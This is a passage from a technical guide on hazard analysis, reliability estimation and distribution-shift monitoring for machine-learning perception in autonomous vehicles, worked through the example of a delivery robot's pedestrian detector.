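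This gave 884 combinations and 947 meaningful entries, because one combination can have several interpretations. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, the work took nine experts a year. The catalogue has since grown to 1,469 entries.

For the delivery vehicle, the guide words could lead to entries like these:

| Location | Guide word | What happens | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Where else | The sun shines into the lens from just above the road | Missed |
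| Medium | More | Fog contains more droplets than expected | Missed until the pedestrian is close |
| Object | Less | A grey coat reflects about as much light as the road | Missed |
| Several objects | Part of | A parked car hides the feet by which the detector judges distance | Misplaced |
| Camera optics | As well as | Flare adds bright patches to the image | Invented |
| Camera electronics | Temporal periodic | A flickering lamp produces dark bands that come and go | Unstable |
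| Algorithm | Late | A crowded scene takes longer to process | Late |

Zendel and colleagues call such entries "visual hazards", but they are closer to triggering conditions in the sense of ISO 21448. The catalogue does not include the vehicle's speed or who is in front of it. The team has to discard entries outside the ODD and use the distances above to determine which of the rest lead to H1 or H2.

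There is some evidence that the entries identify difficult images. The researchers looked for the listed problems in three datasets for stereo vision, where an algorithm estimates depth by comparing two images. Six algorithms performed clearly worse on the affected parts than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), a follow-up with five datasets and nine algorithms, again found that frames with listed problems tended to be the difficult ones. Stereo matching is a different task from detecting pedestrians, so the delivery team would have to repeat the comparison with its own detector.

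An FMEA can provide more detail about the camera itself. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists 26 failures, from a cracked lens to a missing noise filter. Seven can leave the system with no image, but 24 can produce an altered image, which may pass the vehicle's check for blank images.

The researchers lacked the data to assign credible risk ratings, so they measured the failures' effects. They wrote software that adds the failures to road images, generated 130 variants and ran six object detectors on them. They also put the failures into a simulated self-driving car. Some failures proved dangerous and others almost negligible. The delivery team could do the same with its own images and replace guessed ratings with the number of frames the detector misses under each failure.

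### When an accurate output is dangerous

A learned component can contribute to a hazard even when its output is accurate. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) introduces categories that include such cases.

The component's output is compared with three limits. Accuracy bounds define how close an output must be to the true or optimal value to count as accurate. The requirement sets the largest acceptable error. The safety threshold is the point at which the output can put the whole system into a hazardous state, and it can be stricter than the other two limits.

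Suppose the delivery vehicle's distance estimates count as accurate with an error of up to 1 m and meet their requirement with an error of up to 3 m. The surface classifier sometimes labels a wet road as dry, so the vehicle keeps driving at 10 m/s although its stopping distance on the wet road is 25 m. The controller brakes when the reported distance falls to 25 m.

| Overestimate | Road | Accurate? | Meets requirement? | Result |
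|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | Dry | Yes | Yes | Stops with 9.5 m to spare |
| 2 m | Dry | No | Yes | Stops with 8 m to spare |
| 0.5 m | Wet | Yes | Yes | Hits the pedestrian at 1.6 m/s |
| 2 m | Wet | No | Yes | Hits the pedestrian at 3.2 m/s |
| 12 m | Dry | No | No | Hits the pedestrian at 4.5 m/s |

The last three rows are hazardous. The third is an example of the "accurate" mode, and the other two are examples of the "with error" mode. An FMEA of the distance estimator might contain only the last row, because in the others the estimator has not failed. Smith and colleagues give a similar example in which a component precisely locates a lane marking that roadworks have made obsolete, so the car steers into the neighbouring lane.

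Each mode can be expected or unexpected, which makes four modes in total. An output is expected if it matches what the team saw during validation, and unexpected if it emerges only in operation. As an example of an unexpected but accurate output, the researchers describe a drone that has learned to avoid collisions by banking left. This often works, but the rules of the air require two aircraft meeting head-on to bank right, so the drone turns into the path of a human pilot who follows the rules.

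Smith and colleagues expect prevention during development to deal with most expected modes, and unexpected modes to need more detection and recovery at runtime. Gupta (2020) lists their measures in more detail in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*. For accurate but hazardous outputs, developers should include known precursors of the hazard in the training data and penalise them during training. For hazardous errors, they should first derive a valid safety threshold and then reflect it in the data and the training objective.

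The boundary between expected and unexpected moves whenever the team adds a validation test. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the causes also overlap. The distinction between accuracy and safety is more useful and takes little effort to apply. For every output that meets its requirement, the team can look for a state of the road, the traffic or the other components in which that output would still cause harm. Smith and colleagues recommend using the modes alongside FMEA.

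### Searching for dangerous combinations

People are good at naming single conditions such as fog or a wet road, but less good at seeing how several conditions and errors combine. Simulation can help, but there are too many combinations to try them all. Ten conditions with five settings each give almost 10 million scenarios, which would take more than 18 years to simulate at one minute each, even without varying the detector's errors.

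At each step of a simulated drive, adaptive stress testing uses a search algorithm to choose a disturbance, such as a missed frame or a pedestrian's change of direction. The algorithm receives a reward if the drive ends in a collision and a penalty for unlikely disturbances. Over many drives, it learns which sequence of disturbances leads to a collision with the fewest improbable events.

The result depends heavily on the probabilities that engineers supply. If each frame has a 0.5 probability of being missed once glare has set in, ten misses in a row have a probability of about one in 1,000, which is high enough for the search to explore them. If the engineers instead treat misses as independent and give each a probability of 0.01, the same ten misses have a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The search will then favor almost any other route to a collision and may never report the important one, in which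 glare causes the misses.

Another approach is to map the hazard boundary, where combinations of scenarios and component behaviour change from safe to unsafe. The delivery team can calculate a small part of it by hand. If a pedestrian becomes visible at D metres, the vehicle can safely miss about D − 15 frames, which is 45 frames at 60 m and 10 at 25 m. A run of 20 missed frames is safe in the first scenario and hazardous in the second. A simple formula is not enough when pedestrians move, other traffic is present and grip varies.

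*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) presents a search method called MLCSHE for such cases. It keeps one population of scenarios and another of component behaviours, pairs members of the two, simulates the pairs and gives the best scores to those closest to the boundary. High-scoring members become the parents of the next generation. Each population is easier to search than the full set of combinations, and simulating the pairs still captures how scenarios and behaviours jointly affect safety.

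The same pair can lead to different outcomes in two runs because pedestrians move at random in CARLA, the driving simulator the researchers used. They therefore estimate how likely a safe outcome is within a region and place the boundary at a chosen probability.

They tested the search on Pylot, an open-source driving system, and compared it with random search and a standard genetic algorithm. MLCSHE found a significantly larger number of distinct boundary regions, and did so faster. This held for what they call reasonable limits on how close a result had to be to the boundary. Tests on one driving system in one simulator are a narrow basis for general claims, but they do compare the method with alternatives, which most of the hazard analyses in the earlier sections do not.

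A point beyond the boundary shows that a certain behaviour would be dangerous, but not that the real detector behaves that way. If the search finds that 12 missed frames are hazardous on a particular street, the delivery team still has to look for images that cause 12 misses. The CV-HAZOP entries are a good place to start because they give ideas for what to add to those images.

Patel and colleagues describe two more recent methods that use simulation. One, from 2024, injects performance insufficiencies into the perception software to test how the vehicle responds. The other searches for critical failures using several populations of scenarios. Both need a lot of computing time, and experts must still use their judgement to calibrate the injected errors.

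### From a finding to a requirement

These findings must be turned into requirements the training team can test, and this step is often weak. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed the literature in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* and found few concrete solutions for tracing a learned component's behaviour back to the system's safety requirements. They cite the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, as a notable case in which problems with requirements contributed to an accident.

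The difficulty is partly that concepts such as "pedestrian" are vague. In an experiment the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. "Detect every pedestrian" will likewise mean slightly different things to different annotators, and perhaps to the same annotator at different times. The survey therefore favours partial specifications, which fix the properties that matter for safety and leave the rest to training. It also warns that high recall, which means the detector finds a large proportion of real pedestrians, does not by itself make a system safe.

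Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, tried to trace the whole chain from hazard to model requirements for a car that keeps itself centred in a highway lane at 31 m/s. They began with a limit of 10⁻⁸ lane departures or similar failures per hour. They used the widths of the car and the lane to derive a requirement that the estimated position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then set targets for the model, including an accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910 and precision (the proportion of reported lane markings that are real) above 0.995.

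They also considered the direction of errors. A false lane marking is among the most dangerous outputs when it is closer to the car than the real one, but matters less when it is further away. Likewise, overestimating the distance to a pedestrian in front of the delivery vehicle is worse than underestimating it.

The early links in the chain are convincing, but the final numbers are less so. Under the researchers' model of errors that persist from frame to frame, the required accuracy is 0.973, but they settled on 0.889, citing other safeguards and validation results, and left the full derivation to a later paper. Another requirement limits the mean squared error of the lane positions to 0.66 m, although a squared error has to be in square metres. If they meant 0.66 m², the typical error could be 0.81 m, which exceeds the limit the requirement is supposed to protect. An assessor should recalculate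 each link, because such mistakes will not show up in a table that connects requirements by number.

Their requirements template is worth adopting. Each requirement specifies a context, a condition, a metric, an acceptance criterion, the number of inputs over which to judge it, a probability of failure and a confidence level.

To fill it in for the delivery vehicle, the team first divides the 10 m margin. It could reserve 2 m for overestimated distances, 2 m for a processing delay of up to 0.2 s and 1 m for unforeseen errors. The remaining 5 m leave room for five missed frames.

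| Part of the template | Entry for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Context | Dry residential street, vehicle at 10 m/s, no low sun |
| Condition | A pedestrian standing in the path becomes visible at 25 m |
| Metric | Frames before the first report that places the pedestrian in the path and at most 2 m too far away |
| Acceptance criterion | No more than 5 |
| Number of inputs | The frames between 25 m and 15 m, judged as one encounter |
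| Probability of failure | At most 2 × 10⁻⁶ per encounter |
| Confidence | 95% |

The probability is the detector's share of the vehicle's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Low sun needs a separate version of the requirement. At 7 m/s, the same reserves allow 17 missed frames, so the training team gets a much easier target in the conditions where the detector is weakest. Shahbeigi and colleagues also recommend setting requirements for separate parts of the ODD in this way, until together they cover every condition that affects the model. The delivery vehicle also needs a requirement that limits false pedestrian detections, because otherwise the training team could meet the limit on missed frames with a detector that reports people everywhere.

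To test the requirement, the team replays recorded approaches and counts the frames before the first valid report. In a 25-frame recording, a detector that misses the pedestrian in only the first six frames has a recall of 76%, but it fails because its first report comes too late. A detector that reports the pedestrian in the first frame and every second frame after that passes with a recall of only 52%.

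## Estimating the probability of harm

The targets allow the pedestrian detector to fail in at most two of every million encounters, and the whole vehicle to react too late in at most five. Engineers can rarely observe such low rates during development, so they estimate the probabilities of smaller events and combine them. Even if each estimate is accurate, the result can be wrong by a factor of millions if the calculation ignores how the events depend on each other.

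### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and works down to its causes, with logic gates joining the levels. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough to produce the event above. Under an AND gate, all the causes have to occur together. The entries at the bottom, the basic events, need a probability from outside the tree. For two independent causes:

AND gate: p = p₁ × p₂

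OR gate: p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), or about p₁ + p₂ if both are small

For the delivery vehicle, the top event is a late reaction to a pedestrian who is standing in the path and becomes visible at 25 m. An OR gate connects three causes to this event. The figures are invented and leave out distance errors and processing delays.

| Cause | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|
| The detector misses the pedestrian in ten consecutive frames | 10⁻¹⁰ |
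| The brake controller's hardware fails | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The brakes respond too weakly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Top event | about 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The vehicle appears to meet its limit of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Going by this tree, the team should spend any remaining money on the brakes, because the detector contributes almost nothing.

The second row covers only hardware because Werling and colleagues know of no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. Their framework for BMW therefore relies on the qualitative measures of ISO 26262 for software bugs and quantifies random hardware failures and imperfect performance, such as late detections.

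### Ten misses in a row

The probability of 10⁻¹⁰ comes from an AND gate over ten frames, each with a miss probability of 0.1 because the detector missed 10% of pedestrians in the test images. Multiplying these probabilities is correct only if the misses are independent. Consecutive frames show the same coat, road and light, so a miss in one frame probably makes a miss in the next more likely.

Suppose 1% of encounters happen in low sun, where the detector misses 90% of pedestrians per frame, and it misses 9.2% in all other conditions:

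| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate per frame | Probability of ten misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1% | 90% | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |
| Other | 99% | 9.2% | 0.092¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| All | 100% | about 10% | 0.01 × 0.35 ≈ 0.0035 |

The average miss rate is still about 10%, so the test report would look the same, but the probability of ten misses is 35 million times as high. With one such encounter every ten hours, the vehicle would react too late about once in 2,900 hours. If, as assumed earlier, half of the late reactions lead to a collision and one collision in five causes a severe or fatal injury, there would be 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ such injuries per hour, about 700 times the limit for these encounters.

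Even 0.0035 may be too low, because the calculation still treats the frames within each low-sun encounter as independent. If a coat that is invisible to the detector in the first frame stays invisible for the whole approach, the detector misses all ten frames in 90% of low-sun encounters, and the overall probability is 0.009. The team can estimate the probability directly by replaying recorded approaches and counting how many contain ten misses in a row.

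### Bayesian networks

The team could repair the fault tree by splitting the detector's failure into two branches, one for low sun and one for everything else. This works for a single condition, but ten conditions that are each present or absent would need 1,024 branches.

In a Bayesian network, each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow leads from one node to another that directly depends on it. Each node has probabilities that depend only on its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Multiplying them gives the probability of any combination of values:

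f(X₁, …, Xₙ) = f(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × f(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Suppose the delivery company adds a radar, and the vehicle brakes if either sensor reports a pedestrian. In tests, the radar misses 2% of pedestrians for the whole approach. If its misses are independent of the camera's, the probability that both sensors fail is:

0.0035 × 0.02 = 7 × 10⁻⁵

Radar does not need light, so independence seems reasonable. But suppose its software discards weak echoes from stationary objects unless the camera also reports something there, because otherwise the vehicle would stop for every kerb and litter bin. In low sun, the camera usually reports nothing, and the radar then misses half of the pedestrians. The network now needs an arrow from "low sun" to both sensors, and the calculation becomes:

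0.01 × 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.99 × (4 × 10⁻¹¹) × 0.015 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻³

The radar still misses about 2% of pedestrians overall (50% in low sun and 1.5% otherwise), but it reduces the risk by a factor of 2 instead of 50.

Werling and colleagues give similar examples from cars. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can both fail to distinguish a stationary object from its background. A slippery road can cause a fault in the steering control and lengthen the emergency stop that should make the fault harmless. They think using different types of sensor reduces such shared causes but cannot entirely remove them.

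A Bayesian network also lets the team combine data from separate sources. Weather records and the position of the sun can provide the share of encounters in low sun, while a test track provides the miss rates. A fault tree counts a first report at 14 m as a complete failure, although the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at only about 3 m/s. A Bayesian network can distinguish the two because its nodes can have continuous values, such as detection distance. Werling and colleagues find fault trees useful early in a project, but say that they often cannot capture detailed system behaviour because their variables are binary and shared causes are hard to include.

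The network includes only the dependencies that the team draws. If the team forgets the arrow from "low sun" to the radar, the result will again be 7 × 10⁻⁵.

### What testing can support

If the detector fails in a proportion p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the team needs enough encounters to make this probability at most 5%:

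(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claim at 95% confidence | Encounters without a failure | Driving time at one encounter per ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ | about 3,000 | 30,000 hours |
| Below 2 × 10⁻⁶ | about 1.5 million | 15 million hours |

A fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would need 50 years to support the second claim. If the detector fails once, the number of encounters needed to support the first claim rises to about 4,700.

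The encounters must also be independent. Three thousand frames from 300 approaches do not count as 3,000 independent encounters, and neither do 3,000 approaches to the same dummy in the same coat on one afternoon.

The mix of conditions matters as much as the number of encounters. In ordinary use, 3,000 encounters would include about 30 in low sun. If the detector failed in 35% of those, the team would expect to see about ten failures and would discover the problem quickly. If the team collected all 3,000 around noon, it would probably see none. If a better detector had no failures in the 30 low-sun encounters, this would only support a claim that its failure rate in low sun is below 9.5%.

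Testing the dangerous condition separately is more efficient. After 3,000 low-sun encounters on a test track without a failure, the team can claim a failure rate below 10⁻³ in low sun. Low sun makes up 1% of encounters, so it adds less than 10⁻⁵ to the overall probability. The team would need 300,000 encounters in ordinary driving to support a claim of 10⁻⁵.

### Redundancy and the BMW framework

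Werling and colleagues face the same problem on a larger scale. In one of their examples, another vehicle has stopped partly in the car's lane. They limit the probability that the car fails to avoid it to 5 × 10⁻⁷, and showing that the car meets this limit would take about two million trials without a failure. The situation occurs once in 50 hours of driving, so the trials would take 100 million hours. Their figure is for an average estimate, and a claim at 95% confidence would take about three times as many trials.

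Their solution is to test the parts of a redundant system instead of the whole. Three sensors look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. The researchers estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2), so that a sensor without a failure still gets a value above zero. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to react if two or more sensors fail:

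p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, so the redundant design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

That saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 involves a circumstance that makes two sensors fail at once. This alone would give the car a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, nine times the calculated value. A sample of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the small sample that makes the method attractive is too small to test its main assumption. Werling and colleagues present independence as a first approximation, and their framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance.

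For each hazardous scenario, the analysts identify the factors that affect the system's performance and then check which parts of the system depend on the same factors. They fit probability distributions to the factors, the system's performance and the consequences of a collision. A simulation repeatedly draws values from these distributions to estimate how often someone is injured. Finally, they run a sensitivity analysis, varying the inputs to find which most affect the risk.

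The first step is easy to get wrong, as their simulated experiment shows. It has four factors: the position and angle of the stopped vehicle, the speed of the approaching car, and the rain. A team first changes one factor at a time over 100 trials and concludes that only position and speed affect the detection distance. It then tests all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for 96 trials, and finds that the angle matters too. In the formula used to simulate the data, the angle has no effect at low speed and a strong effect at high speed. The team had changed the angle only at low speed in the first 100 trials, so more trials of the same kind would not have helped. A delivery team that tests low sun only on a dry road, and a wet road only under cloud, could likewise miss the glare of low sun on a wet road.

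Sensitivity analysis is just as useful for the delivery vehicle. Halving the detector's miss rate outside low sun would considerably reduce its average miss rate but leave the probability of ten misses at 0.0035. Reducing the miss rate in low sun from 90% to 50% would lower the average by only 0.4 percentage points but cut the probability of ten misses to 10⁻⁵, if the frames within an encounter are independent.

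The framework needs data from several sources. Cars already on the road can record how often a scenario occurs, but they have older sensors, so Werling and colleagues also need a development fleet with the new sensors and test-track experiments for rare situations. The framework supported the regulatory approval of BMW's Level 3 system, but they warn that they made their examples somewhat less realistic for clarity, so the numbers above do not measure the safety of that system.

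### Weighting errors by how often inputs occur

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* addresses a more basic quantity, the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. This depends on the classifier and on its operational profile, the probability with which each kind of input occurs in use. The researchers define it as:

λ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

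I(x) is 1 if the classifier misclassifies input x and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. An error on a common input therefore counts for more than an error on a rare one.

Nobody can check every possible image, so the researchers divide the inputs into small cells and replace the integral with a sum:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

They estimate it in four steps:

1. They make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. This relies on the observation that images of different classes keep a minimum distance from each other.
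2. They estimate Opᵢ, the probability that an input falls into cell i, from the density of recorded data around it.
3. They draw random inputs from the cell and count the proportion that the classifier gets wrong, λᵢ. This is a test of local robustness, the classifier's ability to give the right answer despite small changes to its input.
4. They add up the weighted results and calculate how uncertain the sum is.

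The team derives the target for λ from a fault tree. It links each cause in its HAZOP to a consequence through a chain of events, then joins the chains with gates. It tries different probabilities for the basic events until the probability of the top event is tolerable, and retrains the classifier if the classifier doesn't meet its assigned value.

An image from the paper's main case study, an underwater robot that inspects pipes and tanks, consists of 196,608 numbers, which would produce far too many cells. The researchers compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and test random neighbourhoods around real images. They also applied this approach to two standard collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

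| Data | Training | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normal | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| MNIST | With altered images | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | With altered images | 16.3% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, training with deliberately altered images nearly doubled the test error but cut λ by more than two thirds. Which classifier is better depends on how often such small alterations occur in use. The researchers assume that every alteration within a cell is equally likely, but acknowledge that natural changes, such as those in lighting, may follow a different pattern.

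The underwater robot worked in a simulated tank with six kinds of object. Its detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false reports, was 0.917 after normal training and 0.854 after training with altered images. For the docking cage alone, it fell from 0.911 to 0.715. The estimated λ still improved. For a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, average precision fell from 0.988 to 0.801, and the researchers warn that a loss of this size may make a detector less reliable.

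They plot λ for both robots but do not state the values, and they set no numerical target for the top event, the loss of a safe distance from the inspected object. They would like to base the target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but such data are scarce. The case study therefore demonstrates the steps from HAZOP to classifier but does not establish whether the robot is safe enough.

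One reported bound needs checking as well. In the paper's simplest example, with points on a square instead of images, λ is 0.004891 and its 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899. The stated variance is 0.000004, for which the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.009:

0.004891 + 1.96 × √0.000004 ≈ 0.0088

The printed bound fits only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. An assessor would have to check the code to see which is correct.

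The researchers state their assumptions. The recorded data must represent actual use, although training sets often contain equal numbers of each class. The errors in the cell estimates must be independent, which the researchers call hard to justify. For the delivery vehicle, the most worrying assumption is that the classifier's own majority vote gives the correct label in cells without labelled data. If the detector consistently mistakes pedestrians in low sun for background, and the dataset has no such images, the mistake will be counted as correct. The researchers suggest having people label inputs in regions where the classifier may be very poor.

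A low λ also does not rule out ten misses in a row. Applied to single frames, the formula gives the delivery vehicle's detector a λ of 0.99 × 0.092 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 10%. This is the same average that hid the low-sun problem. The researchers avoid dependent frames by counting only the image in which an object first appears, and they leave detection timing and object tracking to future work. The delivery team would do better to treat a whole encounter as one input.

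### Separate estimates for each situation

An average over all conditions can also hide how little evidence there is for some of them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the ODD into situations, such as "rain, night", keeps a separate estimate for each, and weights these estimates by how often the situations occur.

For a situation with r successes and s failures, the expected success rate E and the uncertainty u are:

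E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption of 50%. With no data, u is 1, and it falls as evidence accumulates. If the system cannot identify the situation with certainty, it divides the evidence among the possible situations. For example, if it assigns rain a probability of 80%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 failures to the estimate for rain and 0.2 to the estimate for dry weather.

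In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates converged on the failure rates that the researchers had set. They then tested an object detector, YOLOv12, on road images from the BDD100K dataset and counted how many of the labelled people it found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
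| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure is almost the same as the figure for clear days and does not reflect the result in fog. The fog images contain only 22 people, so the success rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 44%. The detector probably needs improvement in fog, and the team certainly needs more fog images.

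Herd and colleagues weighted the situations, combined them and got 65.3% again, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple total. Agreement is expected if the weights reflect how often each situation occurs in the same dataset. The method becomes more useful when the vehicle's surroundings differ from those in the dataset. If 10% of a vehicle's encounters were in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest on clear days, the expected success rate would be 61%.

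Recording evidence under the wrong situation can make the estimated success rate both higher and more certain. Under the formulas of Herd and colleagues, if the system wrongly assigns just 1% of the clear-day evidence to fog at dawn or dusk, the expected success rate there rises from 25% to 51%, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. This suggests a greater risk of overconfidence than Herd and colleagues inferred from their own test, in which they moved clear-day evidence to other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations. Before the delivery team uses field data in this way, it should test how often the vehicle misjudges the weather.

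The experiment also gives a distant, half-hidden person the same weight as someone directly in front of the car, and treats detections within the same situation as independent. Neither choice suits a limit on late reactions. The delivery team could keep the formulas but count encounters instead of detections, with an encounter counted as a success if the system first reports the person by the time they are 15 m away.

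The number of situations is harder to control, because ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049 situations. Most would contain no data, so their estimates would stay at the neutral 50%. Herd and colleagues suggest arranging the situations in a hierarchy or splitting them into separate factors. The team can use the experiments in the BMW framework to choose which conditions to keep. If neither rain nor the time of day changes how late the detector first reports a pedestrian, alone or in combination with other conditions, the team can merge those situations and pool their data. The team should keep low sun as a separate condition even if the data include few encounters in low sun.

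## Analysing and monitoring distribution shift

The estimates in the previous section assumed that 1% of the delivery vehicle's encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun. If the company moves its deliveries to the late afternoon, that share rises and the estimates no longer hold.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be a camera image and y the correct answer to whether a pedestrian is in the vehicle's path. The probability of meeting a given image with a given answer has two equivalent forms:

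p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x) = p(x | y) × p(y)

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use these factors to define three types of distribution shift:

- Covariate shift: p(x) changes, while p(y | x) stays the same.
- Label shift: p(y) changes, while p(x | y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes, while p(x) stays the same.

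Moving deliveries to the late afternoon causes a covariate shift. Low-sun images become more common, but the correct answer for each image stays the same. The detector does worse overall because it performs poorly on low-sun images.

If a school opens on the route, the share of images with a pedestrian in the path might rise from 2% to 6%. This is a label shift, because the pedestrians look the same as before but there are more of them. It changes how the vehicle should treat doubtful images. Suppose a certain dark shape appears in 10% of images with a pedestrian in the path and 1% of images without. The probability that the shape is a pedestrian was:

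0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 17%

With the school open, it is 39%. The detector's scores still reflect the old figure, so its threshold now dismisses too many people.

Concept shift would occur, for example, if the company fitted a parcel rack that widened the vehicle from 1.2 m to 1.6 m. Someone standing 0.7 m from the vehicle's centre line would previously have been beside its path but would now be in it, so the correct answer for the same camera image would change.

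A monitor that compares new images with old ones cannot detect this. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, confirms that input statistics contain no corrective signal when p(x) has not changed. Its other monitoring was slow, with a detection rate of only 11.3% within 2,000 probes for a conditional shift with a severity of 2.5%. The delivery team can more simply require a safety review whenever somebody changes the vehicle's dimensions.

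The types can also occur together, as *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) points out. Winter, for example, brings both more low sun and fewer people on the street. Identifying the type still helps the team choose a remedy. *Available Guardrails* could repair a label shift by reweighting the data. When 30% of inputs fell outside the classifier's task, exact reweighting raised its precision from 0.753 to 0.935, but the classifier then returned an answer only 45.5% of the time.

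Names for the types of shift vary between publications. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" for label and concept shift together, and they illustrate label shift with a new class rather than a changed class frequency. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, call a new class "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for a known kind of object with unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector learned from summer images. An assessor who reads that a monitor "covers semantic shift" should therefore ask for an example.

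### Inside the ODD, outside it or in the vehicle

The mathematical type of a shift describes how the data changed. The team also needs to know where the change came from to decide who has to act.

| Origin | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Low sun becomes more frequent | The safety team updates its risk estimate, and the training team collects more images |
| Departure from the ODD | A delay keeps the vehicle out after sunset | The vehicle has to notice and stop driving |
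| Change of the system | Technicians fit a new camera with stronger contrast | The training team tests the detector with the new camera before release |

Inside the ODD, Hodge and colleagues also distinguish regions with too little training data from regions the model failed to learn properly, where collecting more images may not help.

Changes to the system are easy to overlook because they may not involve the model. Hodge and colleagues mention a worn camera mounting that vibrates, and a software module that supplies temperatures in Celsius when the system expects Fahrenheit. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) follows data from the environment through the data pipeline and the model to the application that uses the predictions. The application can itself cause a shift, because its decisions determine which cases the model receives next. For example, if the delivery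 vehicle's route planner avoids streets where the vehicle often stops for pedestrians, later training data will contain fewer pedestrians.

Industrial systems face similar changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of models that predict electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity. These models fail when the climate changes or customers adopt renewable energy.

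### Listing assumptions before deployment

The team can look for many of these changes before the first delivery. It lists the assumptions about the world and the vehicle that are built into the training data. For each one, it asks what could make the assumption false, how quickly that could happen, and what would reveal it.

| Assumption | What could change it | How fast | What would reveal it |
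|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of encounters happen in low sun | Season, timetable, a new east–west street | Weeks, or overnight with a new timetable | The sun's position relative to the vehicle's heading |
| Pedestrians wear summer clothes | Cold weather | Days to weeks | Labels for a random sample of recent images |
| All images come from one camera model, 1 m above the road | A repair, a loose mounting | Within a day | Parts records, the height of the horizon in the image |
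| 2% of images show a pedestrian in the path | A school opens | Overnight | Labels for a random sample |
| The vehicle is 1.2 m wide | A wider parcel rack | Overnight | A review of design changes |
| Every road user belongs to a known class | A new kind of scooter | Months | Remote operators' reports, images unlike the training data |

The sample has to be random because the server's usual selection and the detector's count of pedestrians both leave out people whose scores are close to zero.

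The speed of a change determines which checks are useful. A monthly sample may be enough for a gradual change in clothing. It is much too slow if technicians replace a camera across the fleet in a day, because the fleet's 100 vehicles drive 25,000 hours in a month. Hodge and colleagues similarly distinguish a lighting failure in a warehouse, which a robot must notice at once, from the growth of plants around an agricultural robot.

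The team should also calculate how each change would affect the risk. The table compares two changes, using the previous section's miss rates and its calculation for pedestrians missed in ten consecutive frames.

| Situation | Share of low sun | Miss rate per frame in low sun / otherwise | Per-frame accuracy | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 90% / 9.2% | 90.0% | 0.35% |
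| More low sun | 5% | 90% / 9.2% | 86.8% | 1.7% |
| Slightly hazier air | 1% | 90% / 12.5% | 86.7% | 0.35% |

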